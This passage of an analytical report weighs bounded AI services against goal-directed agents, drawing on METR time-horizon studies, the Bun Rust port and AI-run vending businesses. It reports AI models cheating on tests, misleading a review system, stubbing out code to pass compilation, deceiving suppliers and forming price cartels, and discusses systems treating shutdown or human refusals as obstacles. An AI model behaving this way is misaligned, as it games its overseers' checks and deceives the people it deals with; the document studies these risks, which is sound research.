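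In the one of these experiments that came closest to AI building a stronger successor, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised that version's score on a safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. People chose the faults, built the audit and restricted Sonnet to producing data.

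The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these they resubmitted an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance, but in eight they tried to mislead the system that reviewed their proposals. All the cheating was aimed at the score for the current task, so it is evidence of poor behaviour within a bounded task rather than of a broader goal.

Many important problems have no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that, even without sabotage by the AI, automated safety research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Chen and colleagues add that some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so research on them could fall behind research on capabilities, where feedback comes more easily. In 2019, Wei Dai raised a related worry that the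 services that make other services safe might depend on many simpler ones and so arrive late, when it would already be hard to restrict access to the simpler ones.

### Services, a coordinator or many copies

None of these sources compares a bounded system with an equally capable agent that has a lasting goal. The cost claim is that the safer system can do the work about as well and as cheaply. The sources bear on that claim mainly by showing which of the two kinds the working systems resemble.

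AI research systems may already be sets of bounded services. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes OpenAI's intern roughly as many agents taking bounded pieces of work from human researchers. If so, the cost claim is true for well-defined research today, because the systems that developers find worth paying for have assignments that end. These systems are also cheap to run. Chen and colleagues estimate that one of their agents costs about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the hardware for training. Eight hours of one human researcher cost them $1,200. The difference leaves money for supervision, although this compares the agents with people and not with a more autonomous AI system.

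Kirgis and colleagues' set-up looks more like Ngo's coordinating agent, since one system pursued the question for days and delegated work to others. If open-ended research needs such a coordinator, the cost claim depends on how long the coordinator's goal has to last. A goal of answering one question within six days is still bounded. The claim would be doubtful if the best results came from a system with a standing instruction to keep improving AI, and if people or a series of shorter projects couldn't match it. No company has reported such a system.

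Most of the evidence shows many copies of a general model working on short assignments. In the retraining experiment, Opus 4.8 both wrote and reviewed the methods, so the work was not divided among the specialised services that Drexler first imagined. Ngo was right that merging abilities that many tasks share would be efficient. But the copies exchanged written proposals, code and forum posts, which people can read. Although Ngo had expected any arrangement that people could read to be very uncompetitive, the leading companies' own models so far work through one.

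This reading is fairly favourable to the cost claim. The copies get their general ability from the model they share and their continuity from the written record. Neither requires a goal that outlasts a session. The reading is less reassuring about safety, because a reviewer that is a copy of the researcher may miss the same errors, and the limits come from the assignment, not from the model's abilities. A laboratory could therefore try a coordinator with a standing goal by giving the model it already has a longer assignment.

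## Projects that take weeks or months

Like scientific research, most projects that last for weeks or months run into unforeseen obstacles. A system that finishes despite them has to keep returning to the same aim. Some people think this makes it an agent with a goal of its own, whatever its developers intended.

### Long tasks and wanting

In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute responded to people who said that language models had turned out not to want much, and who asked when those who had predicted agents would change their minds. He replied that the models of the time also couldn't carry out large, novel engineering projects, and that the two observations were more or less the same fact.

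Soares used "wanting" only to describe a pattern of behaviour, in which a system brings about an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. We don't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out an orange, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples. A system that picks a new target whenever something goes wrong will rarely reach its first one, so Soares thought the link between long tasks and wanting was almost a tautology. He added that wanting comes in degrees, and that a chess program that wins however its opponent moves already shows a little of it.

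His second claim, which he supported with less argument, was that the goal a system keeps returning to might differ from the one its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people came to want good meals and friends who admired them, and they invented contraception. A system that had become very good at removing obstacles might similarly pursue something nobody asked for, and it would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle to remove.

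Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that Soares was overstating the connection. If a system is good at working out which action would produce the most of X, people can test whether it wants X by asking which action would produce the most of Y. If it answers just as well, it has a planning skill that anyone can use for a different goal. Language models already suggest ways around obstacles to a goal they are given, and a new prompt can change that goal. The usual arguments about AI risk require a stronger sense of "wanting", because they depend on people being unable to control or test what a system wants. Christiano thought Soares's argument was persuasive mostly because it switched between these two senses.

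Christiano agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things, but he expected the cause to be training that rewards a system across many different situations. Such training could make a system want the reward itself, or something that regularly comes with it, even if the system only ever did short tasks. He also asked Soares to name a task that AI systems couldn't do until they wanted things. Another commenter tried to set up a test by predicting that by December 2025, AI systems no more agent-like than GPT-4 could write novels as good as a typical bookshop novel. Others objected that nobody knew how to measure how agent-like a system was.

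A third participant described a system between the two views. An employee can do good work for months on a project they don't care about, because a manager who does care keeps telling them what to do next. A language model could work the same way. For example, a person might review each hour of its work and rate how much it seemed to help with a goal six months away. Training on those ratings would teach the model to take steps that the reviewer thinks will help, which is different from wanting the result. The model, the manager and the instructions together would still reach a distant goal despite obstacles, so the whole arrangement would want that goal in Soares's sense. But the model, which is the part people understand least, would want at most to follow its current instructions.

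A commenter sympathetic to Soares answered that this still counts as wanting, and that whether people can see and control the want is a separate question. It seems best to separate the two questions. Soares is right that something has to keep aiming at the result, but his argument doesn't show that it has to be the model. Both commenters accepted that a model's wants would be harder to control if most of its ability came from reinforcement learning.

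### What obstacles do to a plan

A simple calculation shows how much depends on recovering from setbacks. Suppose a project has *n* steps, each with a chance *q* of meeting an obstacle that would end the project, and the system overcomes a share *r* of these obstacles. If the obstacles are independent, the chance of finishing is

P = (1 − *q*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

With 200 steps and a 5% chance of an obstacle at each, a project that runs to the end will meet about ten obstacles.

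| Share of obstacles overcome | Chance of finishing 200 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% (a fixed plan) | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 13% |
| 95% | 61% |
| 99% | 90% |

A fixed plan has almost no chance of success, and even a system that overcomes 80% of obstacles usually fails. Longer projects require the system to overcome an even larger share. With 400 steps, it would have to overcome 97.5% of obstacles to keep its 61% chance of success.

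However, the formula doesn't depend on who overcomes the obstacles. It gives the same answer for one agent that has had the goal since the first step and for 200 workers who each know only their own step, provided that they recover equally often. The workers may recover less often, because someone who knows only one step could miss a solution that requires changing an earlier one.

Dividing the work also means handing it over from one session to the next. Suppose 20 sessions do ten steps each, and each of the 19 handovers has a 1% chance of losing something essential. The chance of finishing falls from 61% to 50%. An outside reviewer who rescues half of the cases in which a session gets stuck would raise it to 64%. The same reviewer would raise the single agent's chance to 78%, so the handovers would still make finishing less likely. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how short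 assignments can compete with one long one if written notes lose little and reviewers catch a lot.

People can be obstacles too. Suppose one obstacle in ten is a refusal, such as a manager who won't approve more spending, and the system treats every refusal as final. Its chance of finishing drops from 61% to about 23%. A system that found ways around refusals would look much better to anyone who counted only finished projects, so ordinary pressure for results could produce the behaviour Soares fears. Developers can reduce that pressure by scoring a system well when it stops because someone told it to, but it will then finish fewer projects.

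### How much goal pursuit a project needs

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) describes something like a spectrum of goal pursuit. A thermostat is at one end, and a thermostat that also controls the windows is further along. A system near the far end takes every well-priced opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, including renovating the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. The far end is a *utility maximiser*, which always does whatever scores highest on one consistent measure of value.

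No physical system can do the calculations this would require, so everything that pursues goals, including a person, falls short of it. Grace calls such things pseudo-agents. A *weak pseudo-agent* makes an outcome much more likely, but doesn't search for new ways to bring it about or change itself to pursue it more consistently. Her example is a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of "if this, then that" rules.

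Rules like these wouldn't be enough for most projects that last months, since nobody could write one for every surprise. These projects need a system that looks for new ways to reach the goal, which puts it further along the spectrum. But the system doesn't have to consider every possible way. If a software library turns out to be missing, it can write a replacement without ever considering whether to break into another company's computers and copy theirs. Grace suspects that her spectrum has more than one dimension, and for long projects it helps to separate how persistently a system works from how wide a range of means it considers. A system needs a lot of persistence to finish a long project, but it can do so while considering a fairly narrow range of means.

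Even so, a long project creates some instrumental subgoals. A system that must deliver in three months has a reason to protect its computing budget, keep backups and make sure it is still running next week. A system working in a one-hour session has much less reason to do any of these, unless it leaves notes so that the next session can continue the plan.

Grace also doubts that customers want highly agentic systems. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules predictably to staff who try to help the company in unforeseen ways. If strong goal pursuit tends to go wrong, it will annoy users in small ways before it causes a disaster, and they will buy less agentic systems. She expects customers to choose more agency than would be best for society, since other people bear some of the harm, but sees no reason to expect them to choose extremely agentic systems.

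This is a good argument for the cost claim if users notice the side effects, but it is weaker if they see only that the project finished on time.

Some writers expect a system to move along the spectrum by itself, because it would do better without inconsistent preferences. Grace replies that a repair can leave the preferences as inconsistent as before. A system might rank apples above bananas, bananas level with oranges, oranges above pears, and pears above apples. If it tries to fix this by ranking oranges level with pears, its preferences still form a circle.

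### Measuring goal-directedness

When a system fails at a long task, it can be hard to tell whether it lacked the ability or didn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a way to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a goal someone gives it:

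goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that the system made full use of its abilities, so even a weak model can score 1. A score of 0 means that it did no better than chance. For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks, and random pairs average 15 cm. If its skill at measuring blocks should let it reach 17.5 cm and it reaches 16.5 cm, it scores 1.5 / 2.5, or 0.6.

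To estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities, the researchers tested each skill separately and simulated the combined result. The main tasks took place in a simulated world of blocks. In one, the model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading was slightly wrong. In another, it had to build two towers of similar height while the simulation sometimes replaced its action with a random one or interrupted it with a passage from Wikipedia.

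Most of the eight models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, didn't make full use of their abilities. They all took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

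These results count against the strongest reading of Soares's claim, because models didn't always use their abilities fully in pursuing a goal. GPT-4o was excellent at building towers when that was the entire task, but no better than the other models when it also had to plan them. The results also fit his weaker claim that ability and goal pursuit are correlated on long tasks, since the models that didn't fully use their abilities got worse results than they could have. That gives developers a reason to train for more goal-directedness, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their measure could help developers do so.

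The experiments used short tasks and date from March and April 2025, when models were much weaker. They also tested only how diligently models pursued the goal in the prompt. A model could score high and still have other goals, so the study can't test Soares's second claim, that systems may end up pursuing something nobody asked for.

### How long a task models can do

The best-known evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its measure, the *time horizon*, is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers estimate how long each task takes people and then fit a curve to a model's successes and failures. The curve has roughly this form:

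chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

METR estimated a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, added to its chart in May 2026. Estimates that high are unreliable because the test has so few long tasks. METR (2026) had doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, but only to 31 out of 228, and The Decoder reports that just five take 16 hours or more.

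METR's idea of a long task fits Soares's argument well. Its typical example is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one. A model with a long horizon must therefore be good at recovering from setbacks, and in the behaviourist sense it wants the result while it works on the task.

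An AI agent's time horizon doesn't show how long it will keep pursuing a goal, because the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The test tasks also have clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate, whereas most jobs involve dealing with other people. The results therefore can't show how a model would react if a colleague refused to help or asked it to stop.

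OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much depends on what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested it in June, it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

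| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR's three estimates of how much skilled work GPT-5.6 Sol can do range from about a day and a half to nearly seven weeks, depending on the method. METR doesn't consider any of them robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

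The lowest figure is the best guide to whether someone could trust the model with a project. The highest is closer to measuring how reliably the model reached a passing score by any available route. That behavior counts as wanting in Soares's sense, but its target is the score instead of the work. This fits Christiano's expectation that training may produce systems that want reward or something close to it. It also counts against the training claim, as do other cases of models taking harmful shortcuts on limited tasks. But METR also thinks that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so people still have some control over the target.

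METR's testing focused on what the model could do rather than on any hidden goals it might have. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's open cheating and concealment. It said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

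Two reanalyses help show how far to trust the wider trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as those taking 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

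METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update whose title describes models as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The article attributes the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, to reinforcement learning. Both commenters in the 2023 discussion expected this kind of training to make a model's wants harder to control.

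Work inside companies may also be harder than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that the length of real research tasks its systems can complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest. The systems may lack persistence, but they could equally lack judgement or knowledge of the project. In the previous test of open-ended AI research, a program kept sending an agent back to work, but the agent used its whole budget without finding anything new.

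### Eleven days, 50 workflows and one engineer

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which rules out many memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to translate its 535,496 lines. The translation took 11 days and used about $165,000 of computing at Anthropic's listed prices.

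No single Claude session worked on the project from beginning to end. Sumner ran about 50 workflows, each of which took items from a list and gave them to Claude sessions. One session wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. At the busiest times, 64 sessions worked at once.

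The sessions worked from shared written plans. As The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* points out, Sumner did much more than type a single request. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other sessions. A second file recorded how long the program should keep each piece of data in memory. He tested the procedure on three files before using it on all 1,448.

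Most of the persistence came from the lists. At one point the new code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, and the workflows divided them among the sessions. Later the lists contained failing tests, and within two days the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. In Grace's terms, the outer loop was close to a thermostat, because it kept sending failures to sessions as long as any test failed. The sessions were far more intelligent than a thermostat, but each had only a small job to finish. The arrangement as a whole "wanted" the tests to pass, in Soares's sense of the word, but no single session had to pursue that goal for 11 days.

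The project depended on Sumner to notice when the sessions were pursuing the wrong target and redirect them, much as a manager redirects an employee. He spent most of the 11 days reading the output and having Claude change the workflows when something went wrong. Early on, sessions ran commands that interfered with each other's work, so he prohibited those commands. When the sessions had to make the code compile, they started replacing difficult functions with empty ones. Some also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within a few hours.

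Some details did get lost in the handovers. The port introduced 19 known faults, all since repaired. One arose because the code used a temporary number, with a comment that a later phase would supply the proper one, but the temporary number stayed in. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that limit. An agent that remembered the whole project might have gone back to fix this, though people forget such things too.

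The port is good evidence for the possibility claim on a project of this size, because most of the recovery came from short assignments, written plans and review. It also supports the cost claim when the arrangement is compared with human labour. It doesn't show that the arrangement is as good as a single agent with a lasting goal, since nobody gave such an agent the same job. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an unreleased Anthropic model for much of the work. Willison (2026) found signs of the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This confirms that the Rust version is in use, but not how Sumner's team produced it.

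The project was also unusually easy to specify. The old program showed what the new one should do, and the tests made more than a million checks that worked in either language. A team designing a new product has no existing tests to work through and may discover halfway that customers want something else. Someone then has to decide what the project is for. Sumner could make those decisions for 11 days, but a person supervising hundreds of such projects would have less time for each.

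Keeping Bun reliable is a goal with no end date, but each of Claude's jobs ends with one repair. Since the port, the team has run a program day and night that feeds Bun unusual input to find bugs. The program sends each bug to Claude, which proposes a repair, and a person reviews the repair before it goes into Bun.

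## Running a company

Like keeping Bun reliable, running a company has no end date. The owners usually want the company to keep making money, and an instruction such as "maximise shareholder value" sets no limit on how much money to make, for how long or by what means. If carrying out that instruction counts as a useful task, the task is itself a broad and lasting goal.

### A goal with no limit

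Any system that really pursues this goal has a broad and lasting goal, and if it can also plan well enough to beat its rivals, it has the dangerous combination. The possibility claim therefore fails for this task by definition. We learn little from this counterexample, because it follows from the wording of the task and doesn't show that a company needs such a system to do well.

Running a company could instead be divided into bounded decisions, such as setting next month's prices, choosing a supplier for the next two years and deciding whether to build a factory. Each decision has a deadline and a budget, so an AI service can make it, or advise on it, and then stop. The directors and owners keep responsibility for the company's long-term goal. It is unclear whether such a company would earn about as much as one that gave the whole goal to an AI system.

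This only works if people decide what goes on the list and how to score the answers. Suppose an AI system writes the list, other systems make the decisions, and the developers train them all to raise the share price. Each decision is still a task that ends, but the systems together pursue the open-ended goal.

Training a translation system for efficiency discourages it from planning to gain power. The same training could strengthen such plans in a system that maximises money, because almost any extra resource or influence is useful for that goal. Drexler raises this difficulty in section 14.8 of his report.

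Drexler's own example is a system that learns by trial and error, has full access to the internet and must maximise the money flowing into certain accounts. It could bet that a company's share price will fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make it fall. He adds that having ways to control a system doesn't by itself prevent accidents or abuse.

### Why people might keep the strategic decisions

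In Section 27 of his report, Drexler argues that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. But he expects AI systems to take direct control of many tactical actions, because speed often matters most in tactical decisions. A person can't approve each move of a defensive missile or each trade in a market that changes within milliseconds, and a firm that insisted on it would lose.

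Strategic decisions have higher stakes and less urgency, so their quality matters more than their speed. People may also disagree about what counts as a good result. Drexler's main point is that a system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options. The directors can then benefit from its ability without giving up their authority.

The system doesn't need a complete theory of what the directors value. Drexler suggests that it apply *Pareto criteria*, which means dropping an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Suppose one factory site is cheaper and another has a lower risk of flooding. The system would show the directors both, and drop a third site that was more expensive and more likely to flood than either.

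A company can choose its strategy slowly and still respond quickly. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, yet that strategy includes the option of an immediate counterstrike. Similarly, a board could spend a month agreeing on how its pricing system may respond to a rival, and the system could then respond in seconds. If something unforeseen happened, an executive could quickly choose from a short list of good options. Drexler expects that events will rarely require a completely new strategy faster than this.

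Suppose, for illustration, that a retailer changes 10,000 prices a day and a person needs two minutes to check each change. Checking them all would take about 333 hours a day, or 42 people working eight-hour days. Ten directors who each spend two days a month on strategy would need only 160 hours a month. The retailer could therefore keep its board at little cost, but having people approve every price would be very expensive.

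The distinction between choosing a strategy and carrying it out is sometimes less clear. Many small decisions about discounts and suppliers can commit a company to a strategy that nobody chose. A pricing system might cut prices in one town until every rival closed, and the directors would learn of this only from the results. Giving a system freedom to respond within an agreed strategy is safe only if the limits are fairly tight, because a strategy that allowed any response that raised profit would leave the board with very little to decide.

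Drexler thinks senior decision makers will keep their authority, because each further transfer of control brings smaller benefits and larger risks. He makes an exception for those who are forced out, perhaps because more powerful people no longer trust them. This exception matters in a company because the owners can replace the chief executive whenever they think something else would make them more money.

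### The chief executive who adds nothing

In *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo objects that a company would have no reason to keep a chief executive who could no longer improve on one AI system's strategic advice or on the way another carries it out. He expects the narrow systems to merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, and he thinks its owners may well give it an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo says Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

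The writer Gwern Branwen makes a broader case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He gives two reasons to expect that systems that act on their own will outcompete tool AI, which leaves the acting to people. The first is economic. As in research, the steps that people still do at their old pace limit the speed of the whole process. When a trading firm's software gets faster, the person overseeing it causes a larger share of the remaining delay, so the firm gains more by removing that person. It might even accept a system that makes worse decisions if the system is fast or cheap enough.

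People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with help from chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose between moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as simple as clicking the wrong move. Gwern says people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

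Chess has one agreed measure of success, whereas the owners of a company may disagree about how much risk to take or whether to close a factory. Keeping a person in charge of a few large decisions can also be cheap. Suppose an AI system's preferred options are worth $100 million on average, and the next best are worth $95 million. A chief executive who chooses the second option one time in ten reduces the average by only 0.5%. An owner might accept that loss for protection against a serious mistake, provided the chief executive can still recognise one. Gwern warns that people lose their skills when they mostly follow a machine's directions, which would make such mistakes harder for the chief executive to recognise.

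Falling computing costs would add to the pressure. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task will fall by at least three-quarters each year if present trends continue. They expect any tasks that still need people to become economic bottlenecks, which raises the pressure to automate those too. If a job needs $100 of computing and $100 of human review today, then after three years at that rate the computing would cost about $1.56, and the same $100 of review would make up 98% of the bill.

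This forecast is about incentives and doesn't imply that the work needs an AI system with a lasting goal. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, describe superintelligence as a system more capable than a large human organisation. One of their four routes to it is a large collective of AI agents. Such a collective could work on bounded tasks for human directors, or it could pursue an open-ended goal together, as a company's employees do now.

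### Choosing what to learn and compute

Gwern's second reason is that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster. A system learns more efficiently if it can choose which data to collect, how long to think about a question and when to consult outside software. An agent can also choose to do nothing except answer questions. Gwern concludes that the best agent can always at least match the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

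Suppose a shop tests two prices on 1,000 customers. It earns $1 per customer at the better price and 80 cents at the other. Offering each price to half the customers costs the shop $100 compared with using the better price throughout. If a system can identify the better price after trying each on 100 customers, it can offer that price to everyone else, and the test costs $20.

The system that saves $80 has made a useful choice about data, but its task still ends with the thousandth customer. Many of Gwern's examples also involve useful choices within a limited task. He counts *attention mechanisms*, which let a network focus on the most relevant parts of its input, as a form of agency, and notes that they greatly improved machine translation. But translation is the clearest case of a task that needs no broad or lasting goal. His second argument is good evidence that systems benefit from making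 choices, but not that they benefit from having a permanent goal of enriching a company.

The comparison between the best agent and the best tool also assumes that the agent uses its freedom for its owner's benefit. A manager who can sign contracts can do everything an adviser can and more, but the company may still do worse if the manager signs contracts for personal gain. Similarly, if training gave an agent the wrong goal, its extra abilities could make it a worse product than the tool.

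Gwern accepts that laws, unusual situations, and the fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing together could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain. His economic argument is therefore the stronger objection to the cost claim, and it can be compared with what companies do when AI systems produce more work than people can check.

### What happened to human review

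*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of accepted *pull requests*, or proposed changes to a program's code. The data covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

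The average active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025. The use of AI itself accounts for an estimated increase of about 1.5 times. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

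Converting these shares into numbers shows the effect more clearly. The table assumes 100 pull requests at the start.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests submitted | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | About 211 |
| A person wrote a comment | About 39 | About 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | About 99 |

People reviewed more code than before, but the amount that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The company would have needed about twice as many reviewers as it had to keep up its old rate of review without giving each reviewer more work. After the target was announced, pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance than comparable ones. Late in the study, the company began letting AI systems review and approve some changes without a person.

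The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, so the researchers found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They caution that this measure misses many faults, including code that will be hard to maintain. The company was unusually favourable to AI, and developers chose when to start using it, so the results may not apply to a typical firm.

The study supports the first half of Gwern's argument, since a company under pressure to produce more let AI replace some of the human checking. It is also consistent with Drexler's account, because people gave up many small checks while an executive still set the target. Nothing in the study required an AI system with a company-wide goal. But the remaining human review became less thorough, and many more approvals came without a comment. If the same happened to strategic decisions, the directors would keep their formal authority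 but use it less.

### Models in charge of a shop

Several experiments have had AI models run an entire, though very small, business. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the model could find suppliers, set prices and handle customers' requests, but the first phase lost money. Its mistakes accumulated, and customers exploited its discounts.

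The second phase went better, but the team had introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and new roles at once, so the results don't show how much each change helped. The improvement would support Drexler's preference for structured systems if it came mostly from the roles and tools, but it would support neither side if it came mostly from the newer model.

In another trial, at a newspaper's offices, one AI agent ran a kiosk and a second acted as chief executive. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Having an AI chief executive evidently did not ensure good management. Even so, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the original project led to AI-run shops and cafes within a year.

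Andon Labs also tests models in simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which each model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, dealing with late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. A model's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, and Epoch AI concludes that even the top models earn only a small fraction of what a skilled person could.

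The models had wide freedom and an instruction to make money, but they fell far short of the estimated human result. An open-ended goal is therefore not enough to run even a small business well. However, the human estimate did not come from people playing the same simulation.

### Cartels, broken promises and profit

The models' behaviour was more worrying than their profits. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run rival businesses and can negotiate with each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor of $2.15 for drinks that cost each business $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14 when its rivals agreed (Reece, 2026, quoting TechCrunch).

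Breaking a price-fixing agreement can be profitable. Suppose three sellers agree to charge $2.15 and share 300 customers equally. Each makes $65. If Sol instead charges $2.14 and every customer goes to the cheapest seller, Sol makes $192 and the others make nothing. Fixing prices harms customers, so breaking the agreement helped them. The number of broken agreements is therefore a poor measure of harm, but it shows how far each model's rivals could rely on it to keep agreements.

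Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for Sol and one for the third model, Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also invented rival quotes when it bargained with suppliers. It once recognised that fixing prices could break American competition law, but later made similar proposals. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, it also began a wholesale business without being told to and offered rivals discounts if they followed its retail prices.

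Drexler would leave strategic decisions, such as moving into wholesale, to people. Here the move grew out of ordinary trading because nobody had limited the model to running its vending machine. The test also puts no upper limit on the money a model should try to make. Influence over a rival's prices helps in making almost any amount of money, so it became an instrumental subgoal even though the test lasts only a year.

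Earlier tests give some evidence on whether such behaviour is profitable. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three earlier Claude models had used deception and sought power to make money. Opus 4.8 largely avoided this, though it still formed some price cartels, and it earned less. The behaviour returned in a later model, Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes the model planning to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer so that it could control the competitor's prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

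This is only weak evidence of a trade-off between good behaviour and profit. Opus 4.8 also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a separate test of spatial reasoning, so it may simply have been less capable in some ways. Deception may help a seller in one negotiation but lose it the cooperation it needs later.

It is also unclear how well the simulations predict behaviour in a real company. A few days before the Arena results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models in the company's own tests. A model might bluff in what it takes to be a game and behave honestly with real customers. But TechFeed reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doesn't think anyone has established that models can reliably tell simulations from real situations. Until someone does, the results count against the training claim, because the models treated an instruction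 to make money as a reason to deceive others and gain control over them.

### What a company needs and what pays

None of this evidence shows that a company *requires* an AI system with a broad and lasting goal. Companies already pursue open-ended aims through people who make bounded decisions, and AI services could improve many of those decisions. Ngo and Gwern show instead that the market may *reward* a company for removing people, which is a claim about costs and who pays them.

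Suppose that replacing human directors with an AI system would raise a company's profit by $2 million a year, but with a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $500 million of damage. The expected damage is $5 million a year, which outweighs the extra profit. If the company would have to pay for all the damage, it should keep its directors. If it would go bankrupt after paying $100 million, its own expected loss is only $1 million a year, and removing the directors looks profitable. The market then rewards the more dangerous arrangement, even though keeping the directors is better once everyone's losses are counted.

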